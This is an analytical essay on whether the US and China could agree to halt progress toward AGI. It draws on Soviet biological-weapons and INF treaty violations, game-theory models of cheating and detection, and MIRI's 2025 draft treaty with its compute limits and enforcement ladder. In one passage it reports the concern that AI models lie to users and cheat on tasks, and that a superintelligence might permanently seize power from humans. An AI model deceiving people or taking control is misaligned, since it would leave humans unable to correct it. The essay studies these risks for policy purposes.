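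Pavel and colleagues compare the agreement to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the resemblance is partial. That treaty recognizes five nuclear powers, while its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In "The Corked Bottle", the leading countries restrict themselves. RAND's other comparison, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, is closer because the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up weapons they already had.

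### How it differs from the war scenario

| | "The Corked Bottle" | "Mushroom Cloud Computing" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Several actors in a close race | The United States is clearly ahead |
| Cause | An accident makes governments afraid of AI | China fears permanent decline |
| Who is bound | Countries that sign, including both powers | Nobody has promised anything |
| What enforces the halt | Monitoring of data centres | Loss of chips, factories or data centres |
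| How it fails | Secret work continues, or a country openly leaves | A country with enough chips carries on or starts again |

The treaty scenario could turn into the war scenario if one secret programme pulled far ahead in what had been a close race. The other country might then learn that it was losing and that its rival had lied to it, and it would find any promise of restraint very hard to believe. Pavel and colleagues describe the arrangement as a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for now but always close to "tipping into mutual destruction".

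### The Soviet biological weapons programme

At least one great power has secretly broken such a treaty on a huge scale. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

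Moscow was already planning to break the ban when it signed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a much larger programme to between 1969 and 1971. The programme used genetic engineering, for example to make plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants working under civilian cover. The Atlantic Council puts the staff at around 60,000.

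Most of these people were not supposed to know what the work was for. CISSM reports that only 30 of the 4,200 employees at the virus institute Vector had the clearance for offensive work. The official story for everyone else was that the institute did civilian research or, at a higher level of secrecy, defensive research.

Moscow cheated partly out of distrust. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were making it too, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

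American intelligence had encouraged this belief. Until mid-1971 it fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Historians quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* call this deception "a horrendous mistake". How much damage it did is uncertain, because CISSM finds no mention of it in the available Politburo documents.

Ambition at home probably mattered at least as much. Zilinskas describes how the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering and realized that Soviet leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. Generals who thought the United States was ahead in military technology were receptive, since a secret weapon might surprise the enemy and had a good chance of staying secret. AI researchers and generals could make a similar case to their leaders during a halt, and it would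 be hard to refute if nobody could inspect the other side's work.

### How the programme came to light

The first serious clue came in 1979, when an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed dozens of people. A West German newspaper run by Soviet émigrés published a vague report that October, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*. Moscow admitted the outbreak but denied that weapons had caused it. When Washington protested, Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention.

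Sverdlovsk casts doubt on RAND's idea that an accident could serve as a warning. After the accident, the Soviet government closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan. An accident can frighten governments into a treaty only if they learn what caused it, and a country with a secret AI programme would have strong reasons to hide its failures.

Firm evidence came only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading weapons institute, defected in 1989, 17 years after the signing. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in May 1990. Soviet weapons officials wrote a false reply, and the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, told the man who delivered it that he knew "that none of what is written here is true".

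Karpov's remark suggests that part of a government can break a treaty without the rest knowing. Pavel and colleagues leave this possibility out of RAND's scenario, in which each country is a single actor that decides to cheat. In Moscow, the weapons officials deceived other parts of their own government, and CISSM reports that only four people at the top, including Mikhail Gorbachev, "know everything". A foreign minister could sincerely promise to stop AI development while another ministry continued it.

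President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and agreed to let British and American experts into military laboratories. Russian negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and procedures first, and demanded access to American military laboratories overseas. The visits to Russian military sites never happened, and under Vladimir Putin the government again denied that the offensive programme had existed.

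The prospect of inspections had some effect before any inspector arrived. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how to destroy its biological stockpiles and weapon-filling lines, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors. Officials won repeated extensions of the 18-month deadline, and advanced research continued throughout. Inspectors threatened equipment they could see and count much more than they threatened research. An AI treaty might have the same weakness, controlling data centres while work on algorithms continues.

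### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American by NATO's count.

Both sides accepted extensive on-site inspections, which no earlier arms treaty between them had included. The number allowed each year fell to 15 and then to ten, and the inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The ban had no end date.

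Russia probably began secretly developing a prohibited cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) sets out the American account of how Russia disguised the tests:

1. Russia fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft.
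2. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher on land.

Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

American officials had concerns by 2008 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it, saying the missile's longest flight had been under 480 kilometres. It in turn accused the United States of violations involving armed drones, missile-defence targets and launchers in Romania that it said could fire banned missiles. The treaty's commission for settling such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without success.

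In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 in return for a demonstration that the Romanian launchers were harmless. Washington refused, because looking at a missile would not prove how far it could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy it. The United States left the treaty that August. President Trump had also complained about China, which was outside the treaty and was building missiles of this kind. A halt that bound only the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country caught up.

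### What the two treaties suggest about inspection

The two treaties overlapped, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Between 1988 and 1991 the Soviet government destroyed its missiles while American inspectors watched, but it continued to develop biological weapons, which the uninspected 1972 convention prohibited. The same leaders faced the same rival in both cases. Russia's known missile violation also began after the inspections had stopped. Both facts are what one would expect if inspections discourage cheating.

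Besides inspections, the two cases differed in how easily violations could be seen from outside. A missile is a large object that a government can count and cut up, while a laboratory making vaccines can look much like one making weapons. American officials noticed the 9M729 within a few years, even though inspections had already ended, because missile tests are hard to hide from satellites and radar. The biological programme went unproven for much longer, partly because it needed few things that outsiders could see. AI has some features of each, since a large data centre is easy to find but the purpose of the work inside is hard to determine.

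Politics may also explain part of the pattern. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, and Russia was poor in the 1990s, so it might have kept to the missile treaty for some years even without inspections. By the mid-2000s it had more money and worse relations with Washington. Two cases aren't enough to separate these causes, especially when both involve Moscow, and they provide little evidence about how China would behave. Researchers also can't count undiscovered violations.

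These cases show that a great power may cheat for a modest gain. Jim Mattis, the American defence secretary, said in 2017 that the 9M729 missile would give Russia no "significant military advantage". Governments that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would be far more tempted to cheat. But the cases do not show both powers secretly cheating, as RAND's scenario requires. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and its alleged missile violations remained in dispute.

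## Why states would defect: RAND's game-theory models

A government that has promised to hold back on AI might break its promise for several reasons:

- it expects a lasting advantage if it reaches AGI first;
- it fears that its rival is already cheating;
- it thinks the technology is less dangerous than others believe;
- better AI would bring profits and military uses in the meantime;
- it expects to hide its work long enough to get ahead;
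- it doubts that a rival who found out would do much about it.

In "The Corked Bottle", the size of the prize and suspicion of the other side are enough to make both powers cheat. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can help determine when these incentives outweigh the benefits of restraint.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later gave it its name. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and there are four possible payoffs:

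- T (temptation), for defecting while the other cooperates;
- R (reward), when both cooperate;
- P (punishment), when both defect;
- S (the sucker's payoff), for cooperating while the other defects.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a nuclear arms race as an example. Building weapons costs a country 1 point, and if only one country has them, it can take 2 points from the other. So T is 1, R is 0, P is −1 and S is −2. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up a point worse off than if neither had.

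"Mushroom Cloud Computing" argues that the AI race does not fit this pattern. A country that races to build AGI may endanger itself as well as its rival. If that danger is great enough, racing alone is no longer better than joint restraint.

### A choice between two speeds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out how great the danger would have to be. In their model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI.

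The country that develops it receives A. The other receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Whenever either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. A country's expected payoffs are:

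| This country's choice | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c* |
| Accelerated | (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c* | 0.5A + 0.5B − *c* |

Accelerating while the rival holds back raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), but it brings the cost *c*. There are therefore two cases:

- **(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*:** a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate.
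- **(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) < *c*:** a coordination game, in which joint restraint is stable, but so is a race.

If the rival accelerates, a country incurs *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so it always does better to accelerate. In this model, a country therefore never holds back alone, however large the danger.

Some invented numbers show both cases. If A is 100, B is 40 and *x* is 20 percent, accelerating alone is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 points before accounting for the danger.

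| Payoff to this country | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 78 | 58 |
| Both choose baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 40 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 42 | 22 |

When *c* is 10, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (78 against 70) or accelerates (60 against 42), so both accelerate and get 60 each instead of 70. When *c* is 30, a country whose rival holds back gets 70 by doing the same and only 58 by accelerating. Both countries can then hold back, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do so itself.

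The same payoffs determine how much trust is needed. A country should hold back only if it believes the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than 18 ÷ *c*. When *c* is 30, that threshold is 60 percent. When *c* is 10, no amount of trust is enough. Two governments that both fear AGI may therefore still race unless each can see what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires ways to verify compliance.

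Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a coordination game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* reaches the same conclusion. The RAND model can't show whether they are right because it doesn't estimate the prize or the danger. It also applies the full cost *c* when only one country accelerates, even if the careful country wins. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racing countries might be more dangerous than one. If the difference were large enough, a frightened country would have reason to hold back even while its rival raced.

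### A model with a real pause

Both choices in the RAND model are ways of building AGI, so the model applies more directly to an agreement to slow development than to a treaty that stops it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If states consider a catastrophe much worse than losing the race, a pause can be in each state's own interest, and a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause even while its rival races. The pause is still temporary, since the model goes on to cover who wins the race.

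In this model one state can be ahead, so one can pause while the other races. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A race is most likely when the two are almost level, which is discouraging because American and Chinese models are only months apart. Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic because they see public and expert fear of AI rising. But wider public concern does not show that the leaders who would decide are more worried. Two of the researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

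### When the choice comes round again

Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also model the race as a series of rounds. Repetition can support cooperation because players can punish cheating in later rounds. This fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both players will cheat in it. Since they will cheat in the last round regardless, the threat of punishment can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

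In the RAND version, the arrival of AGI ends the game, and nobody knows when that will happen. Each round has a probability *p* of passing without AGI. Until it arrives, countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress: C per round if both hold back, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country must keep the same pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when:

**((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*] < C − F**

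With the earlier numbers (*c* = 10 and a 20 percent chance of AGI in each round), the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so careful development would have to earn 2 points more per round than accelerating alone. That might happen if customers distrusted rushed products, but companies usually earn more by releasing better models sooner.

Countries have a better chance if they can respond to each other. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. The cheater gets better odds of winning for only one round, but it brings on the danger permanently. Leaving out the interim returns, restraint holds if:

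***c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B)**

The right side is now 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, well below 10, so the threat prevents a race that the one-off game would have produced. The threat stops working once the chance of AGI in the next round exceeds 10 ÷ 18, or about 56 percent, so governments would be most tempted to defect when they thought AGI was close.

In the model, the probability *p* is the same whatever the countries do, so two careful countries reach AGI as soon, on average, as two racing ones. This simplification leaves out the main reason to slow down, which is to gain more time for safety research.

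### How quickly a rival must notice

The grim trigger assumes that a country discovers cheating after one round. Suppose instead that discovery takes *k* rounds, and let *d*, the discount factor, be the value today of one point in the next round. A country that keeps the agreement earns R in every round. A cheater earns T for *k* rounds and P in every round after that. Adding up each stream of payoffs gives:

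- **Keeping the agreement:** R ÷ (1 − *d*)
- **Cheating:** [T(1 − *dᵏ*) + P*dᵏ*] ÷ (1 − *d*)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if:

***dᵏ* ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)**

For example, if T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the right side is 0.5. The slower the detection, the more a government must care about the future:

| Rounds before detection | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
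| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

If each round is a year and governments are patient (*d* = 0.95), restraint would hold even if cheating took 13 years to discover. This estimate is far too optimistic for AI, because it assumes the cheater loses its advantage as soon as its rival finds out.

Slow detection does more harm in the RAND game because AGI may arrive before anyone notices the cheating. The right side of the grim-trigger condition becomes (1 − *pᵏ*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B). With the same numbers as before, it rises to 8.8 if detection takes three rounds and 10.6 if it takes four. Since *c* is 10, the agreement holds in the first case but fails in the second.

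### When the cheater wins first

If a cheater is certain to gain a permanent lead before its rival notices, it earns 5 points in every round, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Restraint is then the worse choice at any discount factor, because the rival can no longer punish the cheater even if it discovers the cheating.

If the cheater has only a chance *s* of winning a permanent lead in time, restraint holds when:

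**(1 − *s*)*dᵏ* ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)**

In the example, even a government that valued the future almost as much as the present would cheat if *s* were above 50 percent. If *d* is 0.95 and detection takes four rounds, that threshold falls to 39 percent.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to a verified pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Gan's payoffs, also illustrative, are 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 2.5 for joint restraint, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. Since (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) is about 0.32, cheating has a lower expected payoff than joint restraint if inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of finding a secret project before it catches up with the leader. At a 32 percent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

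Equally advanced countries are harder to deter, because a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If even a small lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would be enough to deter cheating. An agreement between equals can work only if a cheater would need a large lead to gain much.

The rival must also be willing to respond. With Gan's main payoffs, restarting development is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so restarting is better. But if a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leading country would rather let the other advance than join the race. A government that knows this need not fear punishment for defecting. In Gan's calculation, the threat to respond becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

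Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that great danger can instead make an agreement stronger. They model two AI companies that can race, slow down or stop, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay, and one that races in secret gains a lasting lead. When the risk of disaster is low, joint restraint can't last, no matter how short the delay is. At intermediate risk, it can last only if the delay is short enough. At high risk, it can last no matter how long the delay is, although a race is also possible.

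The two papers differ on whether a cheater has reason to fear its own project. Gan assumes that a successful secret advance leaves the cheater better off than restraint would. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case it doesn't, so neither company needs a threat to deter it. Faster detection matters most when AI is dangerous enough to worry governments but not so dangerous that the risk alone stops them from developing it.

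### Root's games of sabotage and shared danger

Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Their economies would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, so both choose it. This is a problem for supporters of MAIM, who hope that fear of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary.

Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each makes the rivalry less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which usually helps cooperation. Perhaps advantages build up from round to round, leaving the country that is behind less able to punish the one ahead.

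In Root's final game, shared dangers build up over time and make cooperation possible. One of these dangers is the spread of AGI to others, so the two powers may both gain from non-proliferation.

The earlier example can illustrate why accumulating risk matters, though the numbers are not Root's. A cheater who wins a permanent lead earns 5 points per round instead of 3. If *d* is 0.95, a future of restraint is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 points. Now suppose that the winner's AI has a chance *h* in each round of causing a catastrophe that ends all later payoffs. Cheating is then worth:

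**5 ÷ [1 − 0.95(1 − *h*)]**

This falls below 60 once *h* exceeds about 3.5 percent per round, or roughly an even chance of catastrophe over 20 rounds. Even guaranteed victory would not be worth that risk. A less patient government, with *d* at 0.8, would cheat until the risk reached about 17 percent per round.

This reasoning works only if a government can avoid the danger by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because they think letting a rival go first would be worse. A voluntary pause is unlikely to help there because it doesn't change the payoffs. An agreement would need to change them, for example by making cheating harder to hide or victory less valuable.

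### What the models leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the companies that build AI, and list the absence of private firms as a limitation of the model. Companies also compete with others in their own country, so they might keep racing even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a public discussion in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such remarks are easy to make, but if the two men meant them, their companies are in a coordination game, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going while the others paused.

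Domestic politics can make a state less patient than it is in the models. A president with four years left in office may care little about a punishment that would come after that. A state also does not always act as a single player, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

The RAND model also assumes that both countries see the danger the same way. Suppose that, in the earlier example, American leaders put *c* at 30 and Chinese leaders put it at 10. China would accelerate regardless of what the United States did, and American leaders who understood this would accelerate too. The less frightened country determines the outcome, so persuading only one government of the danger achieves little.

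Suspicion can also keep two sides racing, even if they are equally afraid. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race endlessly. Detecting a rival's stop sooner does not always help, because it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

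Restraint is harder when more countries are involved. If a country has five rivals and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is 59 percent. That is just below the 60 percent needed in the two-country example with *c* at 30, though a full model with six countries would have a somewhat different threshold.

The payoff for coming second may also be higher than in the models, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. If B is 80 instead of 40, accelerating alone is worth only 6 points. With *c* at 10, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. A promise to share the benefits of AGI could therefore reduce the temptation to race, although the commitment problem would make the promise hard to believe.

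## A draft treaty: the 2025 proposal to halt work towards superintelligence

The game-theory models do not specify what two governments that wanted to stop would promise each other. The most detailed proposal so far is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues, four researchers at MIRI, published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles come with commentary and precedents, mostly from arms control. The agreement would ban the development of superintelligence and limit the training and research that might lead to it, but people could keep using the AI they already have.

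### The premise about extinction

Scher and colleagues begin with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Nobody can interpret a modern model's billions of weights well, so nobody can reliably give it a particular goal or predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Developers already struggle to stop their models from lying to users and cheating on tasks. A superintelligence with the same faults might permanently take power from humans, leaving them unable to correct the mistake.

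Many experts do not share this premise. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, most respondents saw less than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 38 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

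Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, since governments already impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent far smaller risks. This is persuasive if a treaty would remove most of the danger. But a halt has its own dangers, including war, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably fear those more.

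### An agreement run by two governments

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if all members agreed. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

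Other countries could join and propose amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI, and a small council can decide faster than a large one. They expect the two powers to attract nearly all other countries with security guarantees and access to chips, and to put pressure on the rest. Other states with enough power might get seats on the Council, but a country such as India might still resent having to ask.

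For Taiwan, a harder case, the commentary suggests copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has declared itself bound by its principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States. An AI version would require Taiwan to open its most valuable industry to a body that Beijing helps run.

### Limits on training and chips

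The agreement limits training by the total number of operations used:

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
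| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train another model like it from scratch, and Grok-3 used at least a hundred times the maximum. A run at the maximum costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

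According to the same post, a limit on abilities would be better in principle, but developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late, whereas they can calculate FLOP in advance. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would require, so MIRI calls its threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to create one with the methods available when the agreement begins. The limit on further training exists because companies have already published the weights of many powerful models. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to prevent large improvements to them.

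Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Members would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. That deadline looks optimistic, since a table in the same paper allows until the second year for clusters of only 16 chips.

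Members would also need to track new chips from the factory onwards, and any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement would normally forbid members to export AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members. Even sales of chipmaking machines between members would need the Council's consent, because a country could build a factory, leave the agreement and keep making chips for years.

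However, chip production could continue, and Gan has modelled a problem this may cause. If two countries stop developing AI while their computing power doubles every six months, a country that cheats later can train faster than one that cheats on the first day, so its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later.

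Deterring the follower therefore takes more and more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving its price would delay that point to almost 32 months. These numbers are illustrative, but a long halt seems to need a ceiling on chip production. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council could impose a ceiling but would not have to.

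### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on training and on chips are meant to work together. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, which the draft uses to define an H100-equivalent. If sixteen of them run at half capacity, the largest legal training run takes:

**10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years**

A run of 10²² FLOP takes a hundredth of that time, or about two weeks. Scher and colleagues give two years for the larger run and 7.3 days for the smaller one, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast.

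Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster would therefore find it slow and impractical to break the ban on large runs. The lower threshold is much easier to cross. A well-funded university laboratory could complete a 10²² run in two weeks without telling anyone, so the approval system depends partly on developers' honesty. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far been harmless.

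Ten such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under five months, using chips worth about $5 million. The draft tries to prevent this by treating linked chips as one cluster and restricting research into training across scattered sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could be used to break the ban in less than six hours. The draft requires continuous monitoring of sites this large because occasional visits would not be enough.

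### How better algorithms erode the limits

Estimates differ on how fast better algorithms and training data would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages the data.

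The table shows how long it would take, if progress continued at a steady rate, for a run at each threshold to match a model that originally needed 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of Grok-3.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Match with 10²⁴ FLOP | Match with 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

If algorithms kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, after four years sixteen unmonitored chips could train a model as capable as Grok-3 in two weeks. Limits on training and chips would then achieve little unless research slowed down too.

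The real erosion might be slower, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A cap on the size of runs would keep developers from getting the full benefit of such advances. But developers can use much less computing to train a small model if they train it on the output of a large one. In a case that Epoch AI cites, this preserved 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the computing. The draft leaves today's large models in use, so developers could still train small models on their output.

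### Restrictions on research

For these reasons the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions cover the design of faster AI chips and better ways to make them. An international office would decide which research needed monitoring and which research each member had to ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

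Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is usually a bad idea. They hope to keep this ban narrow, and they think so few people can do the work that governments could check whether researchers comply. The leading companies employ about 5,000 such researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But the line between general and specialized research would be hard to draw. A cheaper way to train a medical model may also be a cheaper way to train any model, and an official would have to guess which use mattered more.

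Enforcement in the United States would raise constitutional questions. The commentary's main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. American courts have never settled whether this rule violates the right to free speech. The best-known test case, over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, ended in 1979 when the government dropped it.

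### From a complaint to an air strike

The draft has its own escalation ladder for dealing with suspected violations:

1. A member raises a concern, and the accused government must explain itself within five days.
2. The Council can order extra monitoring or require the violator to give up chips.
3. Members can impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. As a last resort, they can sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force.

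Force must be necessary and proportionate, and must end once the danger has passed. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to change a government or take territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that these rules make war less likely. Governments that understood the danger of superintelligence might attack a rogue project even without the agreement, and the agreement would give them other options to try first. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like earlier ones in which former enemies united against a common threat.

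That description fits a joint attack by the United States and China on a smaller country. Unlike the powers at war in "Mushroom Cloud Computing", they would be on the same side, trying to stop a project instead of protecting their rank. The attack could still be bloody, and the target might never have agreed to the rules. The commentary's precedents include Stuxnet, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the 2025 strikes on Iran, none of which involved a target with nuclear weapons.

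If the cheater is the United States or China, the last step looks much like the war the treaty is meant to prevent. The Council's decisions must be unanimous, and the draft makes no exception for an accused member, so either power could block a ruling against itself. The other could then act alone, because members do not need permission to use force. The Council reviews an attack only afterwards, and the attacker could veto any criticism. The United States would have promised not to retaliate if China bombed an American data centre, but it is hard to imagine a president keeping that promise.

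The draft also makes it quite easy to justify force legally. It assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, even though a run just over the limit costs only about a million dollars. Force must be proportionate, which should protect minor offenders, but the attacker is the first to judge what is proportionate. The draft calls such attacks "pre-emptive", although many would be preventive, because the targeted project might be years from success.

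Scher and colleagues reply that deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance. Clear rules would probably help against a small country that misjudged how seriously others took the danger. Between nuclear powers, the lower steps are more useful, because a quick explanation or an extra inspection could clear up a false alarm that might otherwise lead to sabotage under MAIM.

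### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up benefits from better AI and hurt industry and financial markets. They also say it would surrender the American lead. That may be too pessimistic, because American companies could keep running their existing models, which are somewhat better than China's, and the United States would keep more chips than China. But it would lose the chance to extend its lead, which matters most to people who expect AGI to decide the balance of power.

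The treaty would make secrets harder to protect. Developers would have to show their code and data to the technical body before any training run above 10²² FLOP, and that body would pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing. Inspectors could not take data away, and military sites could get less intrusive checks, but an American company would still have good reason to worry that a Chinese inspector would remember its secrets.

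The agreement would also give governments new powers to track researchers and control computing, which an authoritarian state could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestricted race is worse, since between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. That comparison depends on superintelligence being fairly close. If it is many decades away, the treaty would introduce surveillance long before the danger it is meant to prevent could arise.

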